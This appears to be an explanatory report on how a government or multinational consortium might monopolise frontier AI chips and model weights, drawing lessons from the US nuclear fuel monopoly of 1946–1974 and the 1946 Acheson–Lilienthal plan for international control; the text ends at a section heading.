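# Public or consortium control of frontier AI compute and model weights

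## What a monopoly over AI compute or model weights would control

A public monopoly over frontier AI would make one government the only lawful producer or seller of the most capable AI models, or of the computing power needed to build and run them. In the consortium version, several governments and firms would jointly own that single producer. Neither exists as of December 2026, but both have precedents. States have run monopolies over nuclear material, salt, opium and alcohol, and a consortium of states once ran one over satellite links. The idea is also politically contested. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued against it in June, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for state ownership in October.

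The monopoly could cover either compute or model weights. *Compute* means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A *frontier model* is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day.

### How a frontier model reaches a customer

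The most advanced chips are made with machines that print circuit patterns on silicon using extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, can build these machines, and Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, gives ASML's market share as 100%.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms design. It held 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares include chips for televisions and laptops. The research organisation Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90% for the advanced processes that AI chips need.

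An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging step joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. If that is roughly right, a government that wanted to restrict AI chips without affecting phones could do so more effectively by controlling memory and packaging than by controlling logic factories. The packaging estimate relies on trade reports because TSMC does not publish its capacity.

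Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. All its rivals together hold only 10% of the market for AI graphics processors, according to Gizmodo. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Google and Amazon design custom chips with help from firms such as Broadcom and Marvell, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's custom chips are equivalent to almost 4 million Nvidia H100s. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 and is now the usual unit for counting compute. Huawei is the main Chinese designer.

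Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, with wide error ranges. According to Epoch AI, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A state that took over only the laboratories would therefore probably leave most of that compute outside its monopoly.

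In training, the developer feeds a very large body of text and other data through the chips. The model predicts what comes next, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, and further training on particular tasks, the developer has a file of weights. The developer can sell *hosted access*, in which customers send requests to its servers and get answers back but never receive the file, or publish the file as an *open-weight model*, which anyone may download and run.

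### Where a monopoly could sit

The most direct form of monopoly is outright ownership, in which the state or consortium owns the chip factories, data centres or laboratories and nobody else may build their own. Under a sole right to sell, private firms keep their plants but must deliver their output to one agency, which decides who may buy and at what price. Under licensing, private firms make and sell the products, but each sale needs a permit. Licensing comes close to a monopoly only if it covers every sale and the licensor may refuse at its discretion. The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries, but an American firm that buys the same chips for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence.

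The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a complete American licensing system as one that would require permits for the hardware and for creating and disseminating frontier models. The memo surveys the statutes that a president could stretch to cover parts of this system, but concludes that Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to establish all of it.

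No single government can nationalise the chip supply chain, because ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and Nvidia is American. A government could own the laboratories or data centres on its territory, but it would need partners or leverage over other governments to control the chip factories. This is one reason to take the consortium version seriously.

A public monopoly differs from a *public option*, which Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* defines as a publicly provided good that coexists with private ones at a set price. The paper gives public schools and swimming pools as examples and proposes a public cloud computing service on the same pattern. A public option is meant to discipline overly powerful private firms by giving their customers an alternative, whereas a public monopoly would leave them without one.

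Ordinary safety regulation does not limit the number of entrants. A pilot's licence goes to anyone who passes the tests, and a safety regulator for AI would likewise approve every developer that met the standard. Sitaraman and Narechania point out that legislators also restrict entry for reasons unrelated to safety. American railroads laid expensive track in competition with one another, then drove each other into bankruptcy or merger through price wars, and a cap on the number of entrants can prevent that kind of waste. A regulator that caps the number of frontier developers at one has created a monopoly, even if the statute doesn't call it one. A safety standard that only one firm can afford to meet also creates a monopoly, but one that would be much harder to spot.

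### Why chips are easier to control than weights

AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. They come from a few factories and need buildings with a large supply of electricity, and a stolen chip is visibly missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if chips never wore out. A monopoly that controlled only new sales would therefore cover most of the world's compute within about two years if growth continued at its recent pace.

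Weights have none of these properties. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing, the original stays where it was, and nobody can count the copies afterwards. If somebody publishes the file, no authority can recall it. Current American law reflects some of this difference. Export rules generally do not apply to published software, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, and in November 2026 the US government widened its licensing of chips in the same rule that removed an export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. (The government had already said it would not enforce the wider Biden-era rule to which the control on weights belonged.)

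It is hard to tell from public evidence how safe the laboratories' weights are today. Wiblin, a podcast host, considers it "entirely possible" in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Chinese government is stealing them. He gives no argument for this, but a one-terabyte file is not too large to steal.

This contrast between compute and weights has limits. Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, so control over compute also gives weights some protection. Hosted access lets customers use a model without receiving its weights, but they can still copy part of its ability by training a second model on its answers (*distillation*). Forbidden users can also use chips remotely. A Chinese company can rent computing time in a third country, and an inspector counting the chips there would not detect this because none would be missing.

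### Exclusion, compliance, accountability

Whether a monopoly of this kind can work depends on exclusion, compliance and accountability. *Exclusion* means keeping everyone outside the monopoly from making, buying or stealing the compute or weights it controls. *Compliance* means that lawful buyers keep to the terms on which they were supplied. *Accountability* means that others can check, overrule or replace the people who run the monopoly.

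Restricting a rival's access to chips can keep its share of AI compute small even when the restriction only partly works, as with US export controls on China. After the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had been selling in China, official Nvidia exports paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power. Epoch AI, which reports this, adds that the ranking is based on rated speed and that real performance may differ. The controls did not stop China from making chips, and they opened up the Chinese market for Huawei. Yet Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

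Compliance usually fails through smuggling. Grunewald and Fist, whose work Epoch AI cites, estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 in breach of US export controls. The estimate is very uncertain because smugglers hide their trade. Even if it is right, China would need millions of chips to close most of the gap with the American cloud companies.

The nearest current example of an accountability problem is an unproven allegation that US officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation into chip diversion. Members of Congress are examining it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A smaller, documented lapse is that firms had to obey the November rule on chips before they had any formal chance to object to it. The rule took effect the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim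 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the government is taking public comments for the 60 days after that date, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company that dislikes an export licensing decision can at least sell to someone else, but under a full monopoly it would have no alternative to the same officials.

### When diversion pays

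*Diversion* is the passing of a lawfully supplied item to someone who may not have it. A licensed buyer who cares only about money will divert an item when

R > C + p × F

where R is the resale premium (what the forbidden customer pays above the lawful price), C is the cost of concealment, p is the probability that the authorities detect the sale, and F is the penalty if they do, including any goods they confiscate.

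The numbers in this example are invented. A licensed buyer pays $30,000 for a chip, and a barred customer offers $42,000, so R is $12,000. Shell companies and false paperwork cost $3,000 per chip. The authorities detect one diverted chip in twenty, and the penalty is $100,000 per chip.

- Expected penalty: 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000
- Total cost of diverting: $3,000 + $5,000 = $8,000
- Expected gain: $12,000 − $8,000 = $4,000 per chip

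Diverting chips is profitable. To stop it, the authorities must detect more than 9% of diverted chips, raise the penalty above $180,000, or make concealment more expensive.

If the monopoly tightens supply and the barred customer offers $60,000, the premium rises to $30,000, and the authorities must detect more than 27% of diversions to deter the same buyer. Successful exclusion therefore makes compliance harder to enforce, because scarcity outside the monopoly raises the price of diverted chips. Penalties are also limited by what the authorities can collect. If the buyer is a shell company with only $20,000 of seizable assets per chip, a fine above that amount adds no deterrence, and the detection rate must exceed 45% at the original premium.

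The inequality leaves out that many people fear prison more than its money equivalent, which makes deterrence easier, and that a foreign intelligence service does not need to make a profit, which makes it harder. Deterrence is harder for weights than for chips, because concealing one more copy takes almost no effort and a single sale can give the barred customer everything it wanted. R is then the value of the whole model to a rival. A monopolist of weights therefore has a strong reason to sell only hosted access and never let a customer hold the file.

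### Who holds partial control today

ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each have great power over one step in the AI chip supply chain and can turn customers away, but none of them can forbid a competitor to enter. The US government can forbid some things. It licenses chip exports, and in June 2026 it issued an export order on two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos. It does not own a frontier laboratory or sell frontier models. Its newest body in this area, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October 2026 and told the laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but a reporting requirement does not give the government a sole right to sell.

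An American monopoly by statute also looks unlikely in the near term. Wiblin describes the president as firmly against any binding AI regulation, and Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto. After the November elections the Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

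## The US government's monopoly of nuclear material, 1946–1974

In 1946 the United States government became the only lawful owner in the country of the material that powers nuclear weapons and most reactors. Private companies gained the right to own reactor fuel in 1964, but the government kept every large American plant that could make it. In early 1975 the United States was still the only country selling uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

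The nuclear material used in reactors and weapons is uranium-235 or plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 to 2–3% for the most common type of power reactor and to more than 90% for weapons. Reactors turn some uranium-238 into plutonium. Like AI chips, these materials come from a few very large plants, whereas a bomb design, like model weights, is easy to copy. The United States tried to monopolise both the materials and the designs, and it controlled the fuel trade for far longer than it was the only country with the bomb.

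### State ownership, 1946

The U.S. Congress created the monopoly with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, and made it the owner of every plant that produced fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers might later produce. It had to compensate the previous owners and could let them keep the material in their laboratories.

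Uranium mining stayed largely private, though companies needed a licence to sell or export the ore. The government therefore monopolised the narrowest stage of production and licensed the stage before it. Private firms also ran the government's plants under contract. By the 1970s it had three enrichment plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. The contractors had to file reports, admit inspectors and obey the Commission's security rules. A government could likewise nationalise AI data centres and leave the existing engineers in place.

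The Commission could give material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for any one applicant to build a weapon. It had to take the material back from anyone who broke its safety standards or used the material for something other than the stated purpose. It could not supply foreign governments at all.

Congress also ended patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and it made all data on producing the material secret unless the Commission released it. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it. Congress barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress never made that declaration, and the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control,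 was never adopted.

### Private reactors and leased fuel, 1954

President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and American companies wanted to build power stations. Congress rewrote the Act in August 1954 to allow both. Companies not under foreign control could now own and run reactors under licences of up to forty years. The Commission had to issue these licences on a non-exclusive basis, so it could not reserve nuclear power generation for one firm.

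The fuel still belonged to the government. The Commission supplied enriched uranium for the period of the licence and charged the operator for its use. A commercial operator paid a further charge for the uranium its reactor consumed. The plutonium the reactor produced also became government property. The Commission paid the operator a "fair price" for it and could guarantee that price for up to seven years. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could enter the plant and take the fuel back, with compensation for any damage.

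Leasing gave the government a strong position in any dispute, because an operator that broke the terms had no ownership claim to the fuel and could not buy replacement fuel from anyone else.

### Private ownership and toll enrichment, 1964–1973

A 1964 law went further and allowed power companies to own their fuel. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it the most significant amendment to the atomic energy legislation since 1954. Ownership soon became mandatory, because the U.S. Congress barred the Commission from leasing any more fuel to power reactors after 1970 and set 30 June 1973 as the end of existing leases. Section 20 of the law, reproduced by the legal database CustomsMobile, preserved the government's powers to regulate nuclear material and control exports.

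From January 1969 the Commission could also offer *toll enrichment*, in which the customer supplied its own natural uranium and the Commission enriched it for a fee.

| Arrangement | Who owns the uranium | Who uses it | Who must return what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The government, throughout | The reactor operator, for the period of the licence | The operator returns the remaining uranium |
| Sale | The buyer | The buyer, under a licence | Nobody returns anything |
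| Toll contract | The customer, before and after enrichment | The customer, under a licence | The Commission returns enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium |

The government lost little control when it gave up ownership of the fuel, because every American power company that wanted enriched uranium still depended on the same three government plants.

Toll enrichment resembles hosted access to an AI model, since the customer receives the output without holding the enrichment plant or the model weights. But toll enrichment had no equivalent of distillation, because a power company could not use its fuel to build an enrichment plant.

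### Checking a toll bill

The Commission charged by the *separative work unit*, which measures how much sorting a plant has to do to split uranium into a richer part and a poorer part. The calculation first assigns a value to each kilogram of uranium according to its share of uranium-235, x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero when the two kinds of uranium are present in equal amounts, and it rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The work is the total of V times mass in kilograms for the material that leaves the plant, minus the same total for the material that enters it.

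Suppose a customer wants 1 kg of fuel at 3% uranium-235, and the plant leaves 0.2% in the waste. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. If F is the mass of natural uranium, the waste weighs F − 1, and the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out:

0.711 × F = 3 × 1 + 0.2 × (F − 1)

F = 2.8 / 0.511 = 5.48 kg

The customer therefore supplies about 5.5 kg of natural uranium, of which 4.48 kg becomes waste. With x written as a fraction (0.03 for 3%), the formula gives 3.268 for the fuel, 6.188 for the waste and 4.869 for natural uranium.

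- Fuel: 1 × 3.268 = 3.27
- Waste: 4.48 × 6.188 = 27.72
- Natural uranium: 5.48 × 4.869 = 26.68
- Work: 3.27 + 27.72 − 26.68 = 4.31 units

GAO reports that the Commission's long-term contract price was $42.10 per unit. At that price, the customer would pay about $181 to enrich this kilogram, plus the cost of the natural uranium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needed about 100,000 units a year for replacement fuel, which would cost about $4.2 million.

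A plant can also save work by using more natural uranium. If it leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.2%, a kilogram of fuel takes about 6.6 kg of natural uranium but only 3.4 units of work. The plant can then make about a quarter more fuel, but its customers must supply a fifth more uranium for each kilogram. The Commission turned to this method when its plants ran short of capacity in 1974.

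### Spies, allies and the bomb

Exclusion worked inside the United States, where no private company built a large enrichment plant during these years. But the American monopoly of the bomb lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949.

In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The 1946 Act could not undo that disclosure, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American design.

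The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium before it could use what Fuchs had supplied. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Stealing model weights would save a rival much more time, because the weights are the finished model.

British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project and expected the cooperation to continue, but the 1946 Act cut them off. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia entry, credits the Act with leading Britain to develop its own weapons. That is probably too simple, because British ministers also wanted a bomb for national standing. The timing does fit the entry's account, since ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947, five months after the Act became law. Britain tested it in October 1952. Refusing to supply an ally that already had much of the knowledge did not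 stop it from building a bomb, and may have led it to build one sooner. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964.

The monopoly kept out commercial competitors for much longer. France and Britain had enrichment plants in the early 1970s, but these could meet only their own needs. Price helps to explain the lack of competition. A new plant of the American type would have cost about $3 billion and taken about eight years to build, while the Commission sold enrichment from plants originally built for defence, at prices meant only to recover its costs. A power company therefore had no reason to build its own plant, but a government that wanted a bomb did not need to make a profit. For the same reason, a monopoly over AI would probably keep out companies more easily than rival states.

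### Conditions on foreign buyers

The 1954 Act replaced the ban on foreign supply with a set of conditions. The buyer's government first had to sign an agreement for cooperation, guaranteeing that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, and would not pass it to unauthorised people or outside its jurisdiction. The president had to determine in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk, and the agreement then had to remain before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days.

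Some agreements also limited how much material a country could hold. Iran's allowed it only about 6 kg of American enriched uranium at a time, for research, according to GAO. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that it stays civilian, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. American agreements typically gave US officials the right to inspect, and the IAEA took over many of these inspections from the 1960s. In 1974 Mexico and Yugoslavia arranged their fuel supply through three-way agreements with the United States and the IAEA.

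A foreign power company had little to gain by diverting fresh fuel. Uranium enriched to 3% cannot make a bomb without much further enrichment, and a company caught diverting it could lose the fuel supply for a very expensive reactor. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, R was small and F was large. Spent fuel was more dangerous, because it contained plutonium that a government could extract.

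The clearest failures involved equipment or material that the strictest conditions did not cover. Israel accepted small amounts of American uranium for research under a 1955 agreement, while building a separate reactor at Dimona with French help, where the American conditions did not apply. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, a liquid that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it described the explosion as peaceful. No outside inspectors had been checking the reactor.

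The government could impose the conditions by controlling American exports, even if it didn't own the fuel, as long as foreign buyers had no other large supplier. In 1975 the Ford administration was preparing to let private companies build enrichment plants, and the same export constraints would apply to their product, according to a paper in the Ford Library.

### Who watched the Commission

In 1946 Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the Commission. Scholars have called it perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which examined it as a possible model for overseeing the intelligence agencies.

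The law required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". The committee received all bills about atomic energy and was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could report legislation. From 1951, some Commission decisions had to wait before the committee for thirty days, which gave it a chance to block them. This rule first applied to exchanges of secret data with other countries. The Supreme Court ruled against vetoes of this kind in 1983. The committee also gained control over what the Commission could spend money on, and by 1963 this control had expanded to all of the Commission's activities.

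The committee used these powers. In the 1950s the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser. Senator Clinton Anderson led the committee's resistance, and in 1958 Strauss turned down another term. The committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured its members that he shared their view of how to run the Commission.

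The committee was much less useful as a check on nuclear power itself. Its members were committed to expanding the industry and often made policy with the Commission. Representative Craig Hosmer, who sat on the committee, complained in 1960 that neither body clearly understood which decisions were its own. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that the two bodies settled many important questions by negotiation instead of public debate.

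The Joint Committee's strong legal powers gave it real control over the Commission, but secrecy kept most of Congress from checking the committee. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

American power companies had no other enricher at home, and the Commission refused to enrich foreign uranium for use in American reactors because it wanted to protect domestic mines. The newspaper notice *AEC Asks Comments to Help Dispose Of Supplies of Uranium Concentrates* describes a plan to keep this restriction until the later 1970s. The Atomic Energy Act authorised the policy, so the Commission was not abusing its powers. But the policy shows how the owner of a bottleneck can use it to help an unrelated group at its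 customers' expense.

The Commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety, which critics attacked as a conflict of interest. In autumn 1974 President Ford signed a law that split up the Commission. On 19 January 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration took over its research programmes and enrichment plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety licensing. The safety regulator therefore no longer sold enrichment, but one government agency still had a monopoly on it.

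The Joint Committee lasted slightly longer. In 1976, Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called it a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. Both chambers voted to abolish it in August 1977, and a statute approved that September assigned its functions to other committees (U.S. Congress, 1977).

### The order book closes, 1974

In May 1973 the Commission changed its contract terms to plan production better. Customers now had to sign eight years before their first delivery and commit to at least ten years of purchases. Those who needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. In 1973 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was already asking how a planned increase in foreign supply would affect the Commission's ability to meet its existing commitments.

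European utilities held back at first because they disliked the long commitment, and some hoped to buy from Eurodif and Urenco, two European enrichment consortia then planning their own plants. On 30 May 1974 the Commission expected European requests for only seven reactors, but a month later it had requests for 33. GAO could not fully explain the increase but pointed to the oil crisis, which had led several countries to expand their nuclear programmes, and to doubts about whether the European plants would be ready on time.

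The requests exceeded what the three plants could supply. GAO measured demand by the total size of the power stations that needed fuel.

| On 30 June 1974 | American customers | Foreign customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | 205,000 MW | 68,000 MW | 273,000 MW |
| Pending requests | 16,000 MW | 75,000 MW | 91,000 MW |
| Total | 221,000 MW | 143,000 MW | 364,000 MW |

The Commission could fuel about 290,000 megawatts under its existing operating conditions. It could raise this to about 320,000 by modifying operations and leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, but would still be 44,000 megawatts short.

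In June the Commission stopped signing contracts while it reviewed the problem. It made exceptions for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel. Fifteen American requests were still pending, but the Commission later accepted all of them.

The Commission had always served customers in the order they applied. If it had done so again, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 standard contracts it wanted, and Western Europe only one of 33. Officials from several agencies recommended keeping to that order. After further talks with the State Department, the Commission instead moved six of Japan's contracts to other customers: two to France, two to Germany, one to Spain and one to Puerto Rico. This distribution may have been fairer, but Japanese utilities lost contracts to customers who had applied later.

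On 6 August the Commission announced standard contracts for the 15 American requests and 33 of the foreign ones. The other 45 foreign requests received conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators allowed reactors to reuse plutonium from spent fuel. The Commission estimated that reusing plutonium could fuel about 44,000 megawatts, equal to its shortfall. Nixon promised the same day that the United States would supply these customers in any event. The government had promised more enrichment than it knew how to provide. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred the commercial reuse of plutonium.

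The Commission also stopped signing long-term contracts. "We closed the order book," an official later said in a transcript held by the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The official put the contracts on the Commission's books that summer at 323,000 megawatts.

Foreign customers responded by looking for other suppliers. Some invested in their own plants, including through Eurodif and Urenco, and others bought from the Soviet Union, which offered slightly lower prices and more flexible terms. GAO judged that the closure of the order book may have further encouraged this search, but it cannot have started it, since European utilities were already waiting for the new consortia. Even an American company, General Electric, asked to buy Soviet enrichment. A hearing record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) lists a letter about the request from April of that year.

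The Commission expected private American companies to meet new demand after 1982. The leading candidate was Uranium Enrichment Associates, a group headed by the engineering company Bechtel. According to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, the group planned a plant with an annual capacity of 9 million separative work units, enough for about 90 large reactors, at a cost of nearly $3 billion. Two of the group's three original partners had withdrawn by early 1975, mainly for financial reasons. A memorandum in the Ford Library shows that President Ford's advisers weighed federal guarantees for this plant against expanding the government's Ohio plant for about $1.2 billion. The private plant was never built.

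Foreign sales brought in $381.4 million of the Commission's $542.1 million enrichment revenue in fiscal year 1974, although $270 million of that came from a special advance sale to Japan. Because the contracts were long, the United States did not lose its customers at once. In 1977 its three plants still served most foreign reactors, according to GAO. But a country that could buy fuel elsewhere had less reason to accept American conditions. GAO had already warned in 1975 that the United States could lose its influence over other countries' nuclear policies as new suppliers appeared, and that this could hurt its efforts to stop the spread of weapons.

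## International ownership of uranium enrichment: the 1946 plan, Eurodif and Urenco

In 1946, a group of American advisers proposed giving an international body a monopoly of nuclear material, similar to the one Congress gave the American government a few months later. The plan had failed by the end of the year. In the 1970s, states came to own enrichment plants jointly through the European consortia Eurodif and Urenco. Neither had a monopoly, since they competed with each other and with the American plants, but they are among the few working examples of several governments jointly owning a producer of something dangerous.

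### Why the advisers distrusted inspection

The five advisers published their plan as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was the group's leading scientist.

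In 1946 the advisers unanimously concluded that a treaty banning the bomb, with inspectors to catch violators, offered no prospect of security. It was the obvious proposal, and they had started with it and taken some weeks to reject it.

The 1946 plan proposed international ownership mainly because most of the steps from uranium ore to a power station are also steps toward a bomb. A reactor that produces heat can also produce plutonium. If countries could lawfully run such plants, inspectors would have to find out what the owners intended to do with the product.

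Inspection would also be an enormous job. The advisers cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. The advisers expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They doubted that good physicists would take a job of policing and auditing. Without good physicists, the inspectors would fall behind the science and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Finally, a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start cheating itself.

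Barnard and colleagues still wanted inspection, but wanted to make the task much smaller. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and build every plant that could make bomb material. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever the mine was for, so inspectors would only have to find the mine and would no longer need to prove what its owner intended.

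This is probably the best argument for preferring a monopoly to a licensing system, and it carries over to AI compute. Under licensing, an inspector has to find out what each firm's large data centres are training, whereas under a monopoly the mere existence of a large data centre outside it is a violation. The argument is harder to apply to AI chips, though, because many lawful businesses already depend on them, while uranium had few commercial uses in 1946.

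### Dangerous and safe activities

The Authority was supposed to own only part of the nuclear industry. Barnard and colleagues called an activity *dangerous* if it solved, or could solve after small alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning either into a weapon. That covered uranium mining and refining (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), enrichment, plutonium production, and research on nuclear explosives.

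An activity was *safe* if, under light supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever the operator wanted. The clearest example was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine, and small research reactors also qualified. With more hesitation, the advisers added power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel. Governments and companies could run these reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority.

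The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones. The advisers estimated that each kilowatt from a safe power reactor required about one kilowatt from the dangerous plants that had made its fuel. In an industry of 10,000 megawatts, the Authority would therefore have controlled about 5,000, and the other 5,000 would have been open to everyone else.

Denaturing, the weak part of the scheme, meant mixing the fuel with another form of the same element so that it would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a skilled government could reverse it with a fairly large plant. Others soon questioned how much safety it offered. In April 1946 a press notice, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), acknowledged these questions and said that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had called together the project's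 leading scientists to assess the method.

Those who doubted that denaturing would work were largely right. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, describes denaturing as a speculative fix that history has not borne out. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 does prevent an explosion, but an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. Nobody found a practical way to denature plutonium, so many power reactors had to be classed as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to own or closely police much more of the industry than its designers wanted.

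An AI monopoly would need a similar line. Drawing it by type of activity would be hard, because the same chips, and often the same model, serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. A line based on quantity is more promising. The 1946 advisers exempted amounts of material too small to matter for a weapon, and a monopoly over compute could likewise exempt small clusters of chips. It would have to keep lowering the threshold as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

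### How spreading the plants would give warning

The Authority would have had no army capable of defending a plant against its host country. The advisers expected any UN guards to be little more than a token force. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries. A government that seized the plant on its own territory would gain no great lead, because its rivals could take over plants of their own.

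A seizure would also be obvious, and it would happen long before the country had any bombs. The relevant chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, estimates that a country would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. The Authority could help preserve this delay by keeping its stockpiles small and diluted.

The Authority would have had to choose host countries for strategic reasons, even where another country needed the electricity more. The plan would also have put bomb-making capacity into countries that had none, and if the Authority had collapsed, each host would have been left with a plant. The advisers accepted this partly because they thought the American monopoly could not last. They reported a general view that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

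The year of warning is the part of the 1946 plan that applies least well to AI. A government that seized a data centre holding a model's weights could start using the model almost at once, unless the owners first deleted or locked them. Spreading data centres among the members of a consortium might still keep a balance between the members, but it would not give them a year to respond to a seizure.

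Barnard and colleagues were vaguer about who would control the Authority. They suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. If the Authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the government to admit inspectors. The advisers left the details to whoever wrote the charter.

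### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

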